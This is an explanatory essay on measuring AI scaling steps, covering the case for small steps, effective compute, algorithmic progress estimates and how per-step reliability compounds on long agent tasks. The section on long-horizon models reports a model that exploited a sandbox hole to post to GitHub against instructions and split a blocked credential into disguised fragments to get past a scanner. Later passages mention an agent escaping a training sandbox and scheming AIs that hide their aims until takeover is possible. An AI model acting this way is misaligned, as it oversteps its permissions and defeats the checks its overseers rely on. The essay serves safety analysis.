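# Measuring the size of a scaling step when AI capability grows along many axes

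## What a scaling step is and why its size matters

A scaling step is the change from one AI system to the next more capable one. A developer can take a step by training a new model, training an existing model further, or running the same model in a new way, for example with more time to reason. Some researchers and companies want developers to keep these steps small, so that each new system is a test that people can survive and learn from. Developers who follow that advice need a way to measure the size of a step. This is difficult because several inputs now raise capability, and they can grow at different rates.

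### The argument for small steps

Most engineering relies on trial and error, but very capable AI might not allow for it, because one kind of error would leave nobody able to try again. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the idea more precise in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). He says the first critical try comes when an AI, or a group of AIs, first has a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning roughly that it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. From then on, its lack of ability no longer protects people, so their safety depends on what it chooses to do, and alignment is the problem of getting those choices right.

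Carlsmith does not think a single try is alarming in itself. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since someone could have poisoned it, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People also landed on the Moon on the first attempt. They succeed at such things by working first in lower-stakes settings that are similar enough to the real one to teach them what they need. The fear about AI is that no safe setting is similar enough to the dangerous one.

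Small steps are meant to provide that setting. If each system differs only a little from the last, developers can practise on the old one before they face the new one. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* argues that a safety method developed on one range of cases (a distribution) may fail outside it, and that a bigger jump in power takes developers further outside. The essay therefore recommends testing only models slightly more powerful than their predecessors. Ideally, developers would train no new model until they could show that the current one is adequately aligned and explain why. The essay also calls for strong defences, because it considers some failures probably inevitable, and acknowledges that most of this would require competition over AI to ease a good deal.

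OpenAI holds a looser version of the same view. It explains in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive as a single moment and now expects a series of increasingly useful systems. In that world, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI adds that insights from earlier models, or from different training methods, are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Training methods matter for the size of a step because a new method could make old lessons unreliable even if overall capability barely changed.

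### What "small" has to guarantee

Suppose a developer's old system passed a set of safety tests. For the argument to work, a step can count as small only if those results, together with a rerun of the same tests on the new system, still let the developer predict how the new system will behave in use. Otherwise the step was large, however little money or computation it took.

Tests can stop being informative because the new system does things they never covered, or because it passes for a different reason than before, for instance by recognising the test and behaving well until it ends.

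OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained to work on its own for very long periods, that did things during limited internal use that the existing pre-deployment tests had not caught. On one task OpenAI told it to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, while the public benchmark's instructions asked for a post on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to isolate it, and posted to GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point. On another task a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them while its program ran. Safety controls for AI assistants mostly check one action at a time, and each action in such a sequence can look acceptable.

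OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that reviews whole runs, and then restored limited access. An advocate of small steps can fairly call this a success, since people noticed the failure, survived it and learned from it. But OpenAI discovered how large the step was only after taking it, when failures showed, before any measurement did, that the model had become too persistent for the old tests to be adequate. Although OpenAI quickly closed the public post, it couldn't undo one effect, because other participants had already seen the model's method and went on to use it.

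### Can a small step still cross the line?

The main objection is that even a very short step can carry a system past the point where failure is irreversible. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divide AI development into a Before, when AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and an After, when it could do either. In the book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they argue that developers must align a system Before and rely on that alignment After, without having tested it thoroughly in the conditions where it has to work. Yudkowsky restated the point in a comment on Boaz Barak's *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), arguing that lessons from Before must still carry over to After even if the transition is smooth.

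The supplement illustrates this with a co-worker, Bob, whom someone is thinking of making dictator of a country. A trial run as mock dictator of a town would be a poor test, because the townspeople are watching, they can still beat Bob up and deny him the job, and he has no army to intimidate a parliament. Crossing the line changes the options open to Bob, or to the AI. An AI might behave well only as long as a takeover would fail. If so, some step will still make a successful takeover possible, however short the steps are. Carlsmith adds that people will not necessarily know when they are taking that step.

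Barak, an alignment researcher, replies that nobody would promote Bob straight from mock dictator to real one. Instead, many generations of Bobs would do an intern's work, then a junior employee's, then a manager's, and perhaps one would become the actual mayor of a town and later run a province. The last Bob could come as a surprise only if all the earlier ones hid their intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks. Barak thinks this is highly unlikely and expects bad tendencies to show up in increasingly large failures well before the stakes become total. People might still explain those failures away, but Barak writes that they would then have had many shots and missed them all.

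In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, Clymer (2025) describes a process in which an AI system that developers can trust with research helps them build and oversee a slightly more capable successor, which then does the same. No overseer has to align something vastly smarter than itself. Clymer argues that the labour available for oversight grows along with the capability that needs overseeing, in response to the objection that this process merely splits one extreme shift into many small ones. The process does require the first system to be trustworthy, and Clymer grants that early systems able to do hard research might already be scheming, that is, hiding their real aims from their developers.

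One commenter in the discussion of Barak's post framed the dispute in terms of two capability levels: X, above which a scheming AI can reliably lie in wait undetected, and Y, at which AIs could take over. If Y is far above X, developers can study schemers only below X, but their methods have to work up to Y. They could take a hundred tiny steps between the two levels and learn little about scheming, because every system would pass their tests. If X is close to Y or above it, failures appear before AIs can take over, and Barak's expectation is reasonable.

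Nobody knows where X and Y lie, and both sides rely on arguments and analogies, but the exchange does settle what small steps can offer. With small steps, lessons from one system only have to hold for a slightly more capable one, and people get more chances to catch a failure while the system is still weak. Small steps do not make the crossing itself safe, but a large step loses even these benefits, because a jump from below X to above Y leaves no systems in between to study.

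### The axes along which a system can grow

Here, an axis is one of the separate inputs that can raise a system's capability. The oldest is **pretraining**. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, a developer has the model predict each next token (roughly a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text, and adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable, such as "Paris" after "The capital of France is". Developers measure this computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and the largest runs use well over 10^25 of them.

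**Pretraining loss** is the standard score for the result. It expresses how badly the model predicts text that the developer kept out of training. If the model gave the correct next token a probability *p*, the loss on that token is −ln *p*. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one quarter gives 1.39, so lower is better. The developer averages this over many tokens:

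loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln *p*(correct token | the text before it)

Post-training is everything developers do to the weights after pretraining. The part that matters most here is **reinforcement learning** (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and an automatic grader scores the attempts. For example, the model writes a program, the grader runs it against a set of checks, and the training procedure makes the kind of output that passed more likely. At this stage the model learns from what worked instead of imitating text. The computation used for RL is a separate axis of scaling.

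The remaining axes do not change the model's weights. **Inference compute** is the computation used when someone runs the model. The same model can answer a mathematics problem at once, reason about it for an hour, or make a hundred attempts and submit the best. **Tools** let the model act on things outside itself. For example, a model with a web browser can look up this morning's train times, which it could not have learned in training. **Scaffolding** is the software around the model that gives it memory, retries or helpers. A simple scaffold might save the model's notes to a file, restart it after a crash and hand parts of a job to other copies of the model.

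People measure growth along these axes by inputs or by outputs. An input measure describes what went into a system, such as the FLOP of a training run. Developers know roughly what it will be before they start, which makes it convenient for a rule, but the same input can produce very different abilities. An output measure describes what the system can do, such as its score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). That is closer to what people worry about, but nobody can measure it until the system exists, and the result depends on the inference compute, tools and scaffolding the tester supplied. Pretraining loss is a narrow output measure, since it describes performance only at predicting text.

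### One step, several sizes

The developer of a hypothetical model, Heron, keeps the same pretrained model, gives it ten times as much reinforcement learning, and raises its reasoning limit from one hour to two hours per task.

| What one counts | Old Heron | New Heron | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | none |
| Pretraining loss | 1.50 | 1.50 | none |
| RL compute | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10x |
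| All training compute | 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.09x |
| Inference compute per task | 1 hour | 2 hours | 2x |
| Tools and scaffolding | code terminal | code terminal | none |
| Score on a general-knowledge quiz | 90% | 90% | none |
| Longest programming job it usually finishes | 2 hours of expert work | 6 hours of expert work | 3x |

Each figure in the last column is a correct measure of how much Heron grew. Company policies and laws already attach conditions to some quantities of this kind, so the choice of quantity would affect which requirements Heron has to meet. A rule requiring new safety tests whenever total training compute doubled would not apply to the new version, because the total rose by only 9%, but the same rule based on RL compute would apply. The two output measures also give different results, because one tests knowledge that Heron already had and the other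 tests work that the new training improved.

To apply the argument for small steps, the developer needs to know whether the old safety tests are still informative, and none of the rows shows this. The step was large if those tests stopped after an hour and the new Heron tends to go wrong in its second hour, but the same step might be small if the tests covered long runs from the start.

### A proposal that depends on the answer

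On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal rests on two principles. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer should pass each capability threshold only after showing that it has adequate safeguards. This is close to the small-step argument applied as an industry rule. Altman and Brockman want the rule to be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind. They write that OpenAI itself paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, and that the pause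 hurt it competitively.

They do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They do suggest using perplexity, another measure of how well a model predicts text, and say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That condition is much like the guarantee required of a small step, because both concern whether people's methods of checking still work.

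However, the yardstick may not track the condition. Perplexity measured on the pretrained model would put the size of Heron's step at zero, even if the new version had become much harder to monitor. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed the yardstick a week earlier, asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. An agreement of this kind would have to specify those other measurements and how to weigh a tenfold change in one measurement against no change in another.

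## How effective compute turns several inputs into one number

Researchers can compare different kinds of changes by converting them into a common unit, usually training compute. They ask how much compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement with the old methods. This amount is called effective compute, and it lets researchers express the size of a step as a single multiple, such as 3x.

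### From compute to loss and back

The conversion is possible because pretraining loss falls in a regular way as compute rises. Researchers train many models of different sizes and fit an equation, called a scaling law, to the results. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. With its usual constants it reads:

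loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The 1.69 is loss that no model can remove, because nobody can predict every next word. The other two terms shrink as the model and the text grow. Training compute C is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade a larger model against more text. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, worked out what the law implies when the developer makes that trade as well as possible:

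C = 5.4 × 10^19 / (loss − 1.69)^6.5

This formula predicts a loss of about 1.911 at 10^24 FLOP and about 1.888 at 2 × 10^24 FLOP. It can also be used to estimate the compute needed for a target loss, so reaching 1.876 with this training method would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Effective compute

Suppose a developer trained its old model with 10^24 FLOP and got the loss that the formula predicts. For the next model it doubles the compute to 2 × 10^24 FLOP and also improves its training method. The loss comes out at 1.876 instead of 1.888. The old method would have needed 3 × 10^24 FLOP to get there, so each FLOP now does the work of 1.5 old ones. In symbols:

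E = A × C

Effective compute (E) is physical compute (C) multiplied by an efficiency factor (A), which is measured against a reference method, here the old one. The new model used 2 × 10^24 FLOP of physical compute with a method 1.5 times as efficient, so its effective compute is 3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is a 3x step from the old model's 10^24 FLOP, combining a 2x increase in physical compute with a 1.5x gain in efficiency.

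*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, defines effective compute in the same way. The term A covers everything except the amount of compute that affects the result of a training run, including the network's design and the quality of the text. Most people call growth in A "algorithmic progress", although the essay suggests that better data accounts for much of it.

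To estimate A, a developer needs a scaling curve for the old method that extends to the new model's loss. Usually no model trained with the old method has reached that loss, so the developer has to extrapolate.

### Adding reinforcement learning and inference compute

Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning (RL). If a developer estimates A from loss, the estimate therefore leaves RL out. To include RL, the developer has to compare models on something that RL improves, such as a programming test.

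Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out a way to do this for any technique that a developer applies after pretraining. They call the result the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) and calculate it as follows:

1. Train a model with compute C, without the technique, and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model with the same C and the technique added.
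3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to match that second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If RL raises a programming score as much as using five times the training compute would, its CEG is 5. With RL included, the step in the example is 3 × 5 = 15x. A developer who looks only at loss would report 3x for the same two systems.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 show such a gap. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, they had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models gained roughly 10x on mathematics and science benchmarks.

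The same procedure also works for inference compute. In one case that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, a checking model rated 100 candidate solutions to each mathematics problem and submitted the best. This improved performance by more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have, but it also made each answer about 200 times as expensive to run. The CEG leaves out that running cost, so two systems can have the same effective compute even if one costs far more to run at its full capability.

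Most of Davidson and colleagues' figures are lower bounds, because they relied on other people's published results. When a small model with a technique beats a larger model without it, the technique must be worth at least the ratio of their training compute, and perhaps much more. Sometimes C′ does not exist. For example, no amount of extra pretraining would let a model without a web browser report this morning's train times. Gundlach and colleagues note the same problem when the old method levels off before reaching the target, since it would need "infinite" compute.

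The 15x also depends on separate gains multiplying. Gundlach and colleagues tested this for pretraining by removing improvements from a small model one at a time and then all together. Four improvements whose separate gains multiply to 3.55x gave only 1.33x together. Over a longer series of changes, multiplication predicted 21.7x and the measured gain was 7.9x. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T because the other parts no longer fit it. If model improvements depend on each other in the same way, removing them one at a time makes each look more valuable than it was.

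Some gains, however, combine with little interaction. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on pairings of model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. The separate effects of recipe and text explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Neither test included RL, so multiplying 3 by 5 remains an assumption about how RL and better pretraining interact.

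### When the efficiency factor changes with scale

The formula E = A × C treats A as one number, which is reasonable if a better method saves the same proportion of compute on a small training run as on a huge one. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the proportion saved by the most important improvement of the past decade depended on the size of the run.

They compared two designs for language models. The LSTM is an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The Transformer, which replaced it after 2017, can look at all the earlier tokens directly. They trained both at a range of small sizes, from about 1.6 million weights to between 20 and 30 million, on the same text. Then they subtracted the loss that no model can remove and measured how quickly the rest fell with compute:

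- for the Transformer, in proportion to C^−0.093
- for the LSTM, in proportion to C^−0.067

The Transformer's advantage grows with scale because the two exponents differ. Each tenfold increase in its compute multiplies the advantage by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4. In the experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that the advantage was about 77 times at 2017 compute budgets. They therefore define the CEG as a function of compute, f(C), so that the new method needs C / f(C) to match the old method's performance with C.

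Most of the other changes they tested, such as a different procedure for adjusting the weights, gave about the same gain at every scale. They estimate that methods became 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and that 88% of this, measured logarithmically, came from two changes whose gains depended on scale: the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of training text.

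The total is much less certain than the finding that gains can grow, because it is extrapolated from runs below about 10^18 FLOP to budgets of 1.3 × 10^22. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25%, keeping the measured result at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also gave a different total, 6,930x.

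If A changes with scale, the size of a step depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who keeps training mixture-of-experts Transformers with the same method but more compute each year. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. They assume A stays at 2x relative to an ordinary Transformer. Relative to an LSTM, A grows by about 63% a year, because the LSTM becomes less efficient by comparison as compute increases.

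They estimate that compute grows 4.1x a year. A year's step is then 4.1x if the reference is an ordinary Transformer, and 4.1 × 1.63, or about 6.7x, if it is an LSTM. Company policies have used triggers of 2x, 4x and 6x, and under a 6x trigger the choice of reference could decide whether this developer has to run new tests. Even 4.1x may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts models is well above 2x and keeps growing with compute.

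One remedy is to always use the previous system's method as the reference. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies already do something like this, and gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and another in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and better algorithms. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so A is about 3.3. But the company could instead use its 2026 algorithms to train a model at the 2025 scale of 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, A is 2.5.

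Davidson prefers the second calculation for his question of how fast AI could improve if compute stopped growing. The first is the right one for measuring the size of a step, because the company did train at the larger scale. It gives 3.3 × 3, or 10x, while the second gives 7.5x. But the company can do the first calculation only after it has trained the model. Before that, it has to rely on smaller runs, and if its new algorithms work better at scale, the step will be larger than it planned.

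Small runs can also overstate the benefit of a change. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from worse material. Forethought knows of no work that shows how the gain from RL varies with compute, but thinks it probably grows. RL reinforces successful attempts, and a weak model may produce too few of them to learn from.

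### When the exchange rate depends on the task

Extra pretraining compute seems a natural unit because it tends to improve many abilities together. Later techniques are often more selective. Davidson and colleagues looked at InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on examples of people following instructions and then with a model of human preferences. This training improved instruction following as much as increasing compute by more than 3,900x would have. The equivalent increase was more than 130x on some other language tests, but on many others the training gave no gain.

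A smaller case shows what this does to the accounts. Take the 3x step from before and add a technique that is worth 2x on one task and 50x on another. The whole step is 6x on the first task and 150x on the second. To get one number, someone has to average the two gains:

| How one combines the gains of 2x and 50x | Combined gain | Whole step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 26x | 78x |
| Geometric mean (the square root of 2 × 50) | 10x | 30x |
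| Geometric mean, with nine-tenths of the weight on the first task | 2.8x | about 8x |

The arithmetic in each row is correct, and measuring the two tasks more carefully would not help anyone choose between the rows, because the weights express a judgement about which tasks matter. Davidson and colleagues similarly caution that a CEG of 5 on one benchmark does not mean a technique is as useful overall as five times the compute, and they recommend their measure only for a rough sense of a technique's importance.

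The problem affects pretraining as well, though less severely. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) asks what "level of performance" means when the answer could depend on the benchmark. Gundlach gives an example in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. A researcher who retrained OpenAI's early model GPT-2 on newer, filtered web text matched the original's score on the HellaSwag benchmark with at most about a third of the tokens. The new text may be better in general or may just resemble HellaSwag more closely.

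Using loss avoids the need to choose a benchmark, but the result depends on which text the developer holds out. Patel and Han were changing the training text, so they could not use loss and had to average ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. A figure for effective compute therefore means little without the task, the reference method and the scale at which A was measured.

### Estimates of yearly progress

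Outsiders rarely see a company's scaling curves. They can estimate a model's physical compute, but they usually have to assume a yearly growth rate for A. The best known rate comes from Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is equivalent to growth in A of close to 3x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects two similar figures, a guess of about 4x by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and about 3x from a study of prices.

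Later work on benchmark scores found faster progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, put about 200 models on one capability scale and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) considers only models that reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model, and estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

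Controlled comparisons at small scale give much lower rates. Gundlach studied a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, and found about 1.6x a year. Patel and Han measured gains of 12.0x from better data and 3.7x from better model recipes over six years, or about 1.9x a year if the two multiply.

| Estimate | Evidence | Growth in A per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | contest with small models, compared with GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 1.6x |
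| Patel and Han | experiments at 10^19 FLOP, covering 2019–2025 | about 1.9x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | small experiments, extrapolated, 2012–2023 | 2.1x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | loss of 231 models, 2012–2023 | about 3x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | benchmark scores of frontier models | about 6x |
| Epoch AI | one researcher's best guess, including post-training | 10x (80% interval 2x to 50x) |
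| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | models that reached each score most cheaply, 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x |

The estimates differ partly because these studies measure different things. Experiments at a small, fixed scale miss gains that appear only in large runs. Models that are catching up can also learn from the outputs of a larger model, which is called distillation. They then need much less compute to reach an existing level of capability, but distillation doesn't reduce the compute needed to reach the next level.

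The data are also poor. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, a fivefold gain each month compounds to 5^12, or more than 200 million times, in a year. The essay's author, who also worked on the 2024 estimate of 3x, accepts a criticism that the analysis assumed all companies had equally good methods at any given time, and that the true rate might therefore be up to nine times slower. None of the estimates fully captures post-training, because companies publish little about how much compute they use for it.

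This uncertainty is large for an outsider trying to size a step. Suppose a company releases a new model six months after its last one, with twice the compute. If A grows at 2x a year, it grows by 1.4x between releases and the step is 2.8x. If A grows at 50x a year, it grows by 7.1x and the step is 14x. Both rates are within Epoch AI's 80% interval. The company could narrow this range considerably with its own scaling curves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which studies whether AI progress could come to sustain its own acceleration, also finds that better data on frontier models would help most. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in its result.

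The estimates may also be out of date already, because most of the rates in the table come from models that predate a recent change in the pace of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, analyses figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Since early 2026, loss (the logarithm of perplexity) has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. Faster growth in compute could explain some of the change and better methods the rest, but the contribution of each can't be determined from loss alone.

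## Why a small gain in reliability per step can have large effects

Estimates of effective compute compare models by their loss or their benchmark scores, usually on short problems. Much useful work takes many steps, and one bad step can spoil all of it. A small gain in reliability on each step can therefore become a large gain on the whole task. As a result, two scaling steps that look equally small on short problems can differ greatly in which tasks the new system can finish.

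### The compounding formula

Suppose an agent, meaning an AI system that acts and then looks at the results, has to complete a task of *n* steps. It gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened before, and any mistake ruins the task. It gets two steps right with probability *p* × *p*, and all of them with probability

success = p^n

To find the longest task that the agent completes with probability *s*, set p^n equal to *s* and take logarithms of both sides. This gives *n* × ln *p* = ln *s*, so

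n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 90% | 37% |

The 50% length is the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing without an error. When errors are rare, it is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Going from 99% to 99.5% accuracy halves the error rate and adds 69 steps. Going from 90% to 90.5% is an equal gain in accuracy, but it removes only a twentieth of the errors and adds less than half a step.

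People have drawn opposite lessons from this arithmetic. In a 2023 talk, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", the AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar assumptions to argue that even a low error rate eventually ruins a long task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) points out that the same formula also makes small improvements very valuable. To go from 64 steps to 128 at 50% success, a model has to raise its accuracy per step from 98.9% to 99.5%. To go from 512 to 1,024, it only has to improve from 99.86% to 99.93%. Scores on short questions could therefore seem to level off while the length of task that models complete keeps doubling.

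### Ord's half-life model

The steps in real work are hard to count. METR instead times human experts on each task and estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds with a given probability. David Rein of METR said in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP that task length is meant to capture something like the number of actions a task needs, though he called that idea "mushy".

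The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding formula to these times. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Statisticians call the chance of failing at a given moment, after surviving until then, the hazard. With a constant hazard, success falls like the radioactivity of a decaying material:

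success = 0.5^(t / T50)

Here *t* is the length of the task and T50 is the agent's 50% horizon, or half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The constant-hazard model predicts that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% horizon, and that the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, compared with the predicted three times or so, which means the AI models were less reliable on short tasks than their half-lives implied.

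Human success rates also departed from the model. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard therefore predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the curve might combine results from people of different ability.

### Testing execution on its own

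An agent can fail a long task because it lacks knowledge, plans poorly or carries out a good plan badly. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that tests only execution. They gave a model the knowledge it needed in a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of many common five-letter words. They also supplied the plan by giving the model a word at every turn. The model had only to look up the word's number and add it to a running total.

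All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although most of the smaller ones could also handle a single turn.

Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on, which the formula assumes does not happen. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. With an error-free history, the largest models were almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did, and making them larger did not help. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A model trained to produce likely continuations may follow mistakes with more mistakes. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground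 Truth* (2026) found a similar effect in long written answers and separated it from the effect of length.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not condition on their errors in this way, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in one turn. At 80% success, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the compounding formula, the lengths for GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet correspond to accuracies of 99.990% and 99.948% per step. A difference of about 0.04 percentage points in accuracy per step would explain a fivefold difference in length.

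Sinha and colleagues caution that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where an agent has many possible actions and can sometimes undo a mistake.

### Tests from 2026

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a digital fingerprint of a text, through a chain of 196 tool calls, carrying exact numbers from one call to the next. At 99% accuracy per call, the formula predicts success in 14% of runs. Of the 34 runs that produced an answer, 21 (62%) were correct, which implies an accuracy of about 99.75% per call. Another 71 runs produced no answer, some because the researchers had aborted them during development. Counting all 71 as failures lowers the success rate to 20% and more than triples the implied error rate per call.

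In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) built 105 tasks in a computer terminal, most with six segments that depend on one another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed about 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. They passed all six segments in 47% and 16% of their runs, respectively. These results match 0.88^6 and 0.74^6 almost by definition, because the per-segment figures are geometric means of the pass rates for successive segments. The example shows how quickly a gap in reliability grows, but it cannot show that every segment is equally risky.

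Frontier models still lose accuracy on longer sequences. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on simulating 3D scenes in code. In one part of it, GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step sequences was about a fifth of its score on short ones. Its score fell much less when it ran inside OpenAI's Codex CLI scaffolding, so accuracy per step depends on the whole system and not just the model's weights.

### Agents repair some of their mistakes

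The assumption that any mistake ruins the task is often false. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 runs in which agents used websites and desktop programs, and identified 1,403 errors. The agents repaired 725 of these without outside help, often within a few steps. One agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar, noticed the problem on the next step and soon reopened the airline's site to start again.

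An agent that repairs some of its errors has a success rate above p^n. If it repairs a share *r* of them, its effective error rate is roughly (1 − p) × (1 − r). An agent with 99% accuracy that repairs half its errors can therefore do tasks as long as an agent with 99.5% accuracy that repairs none. If the 99% agent repairs nine-tenths of its errors, the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693, ignoring the steps it spends on repairs.

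Compounding therefore still applies, but to the errors that the model leaves unrepaired. A developer can enable a model to complete longer tasks by preventing errors or by improving repair, and the two gains multiply. On largely the same desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 588 errors in 304 runs and repaired 46% of them, while the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 343 errors in 339 runs and repaired 66%. Each change was less than twofold, but together they reduced the number of unrepaired errors per run by a factor of three.

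Models may not get better at repairing errors as they get better at avoiding them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes an "Error Depth Hypothesis", under which stronger models make fewer errors but the remaining ones are deeper and harder for the models to correct unaided. In that case *r* would fall as *p* rose, which would cancel part of the gain. The evidence on reasoning models is mixed. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that they recovered from failures at two to three times the rate of ordinary models on some problems, but at a lower rate than ordinary models on one logic benchmark.

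### Errors come in clusters

The formula also treats errors as independent. If errors cluster on certain tasks, more runs are free of errors at the same average error rate. Suppose an agent's error rate per step averages 1%, but is zero on half of all tasks and 2% on the other half. The agent succeeds on 57% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if the errors were independent.

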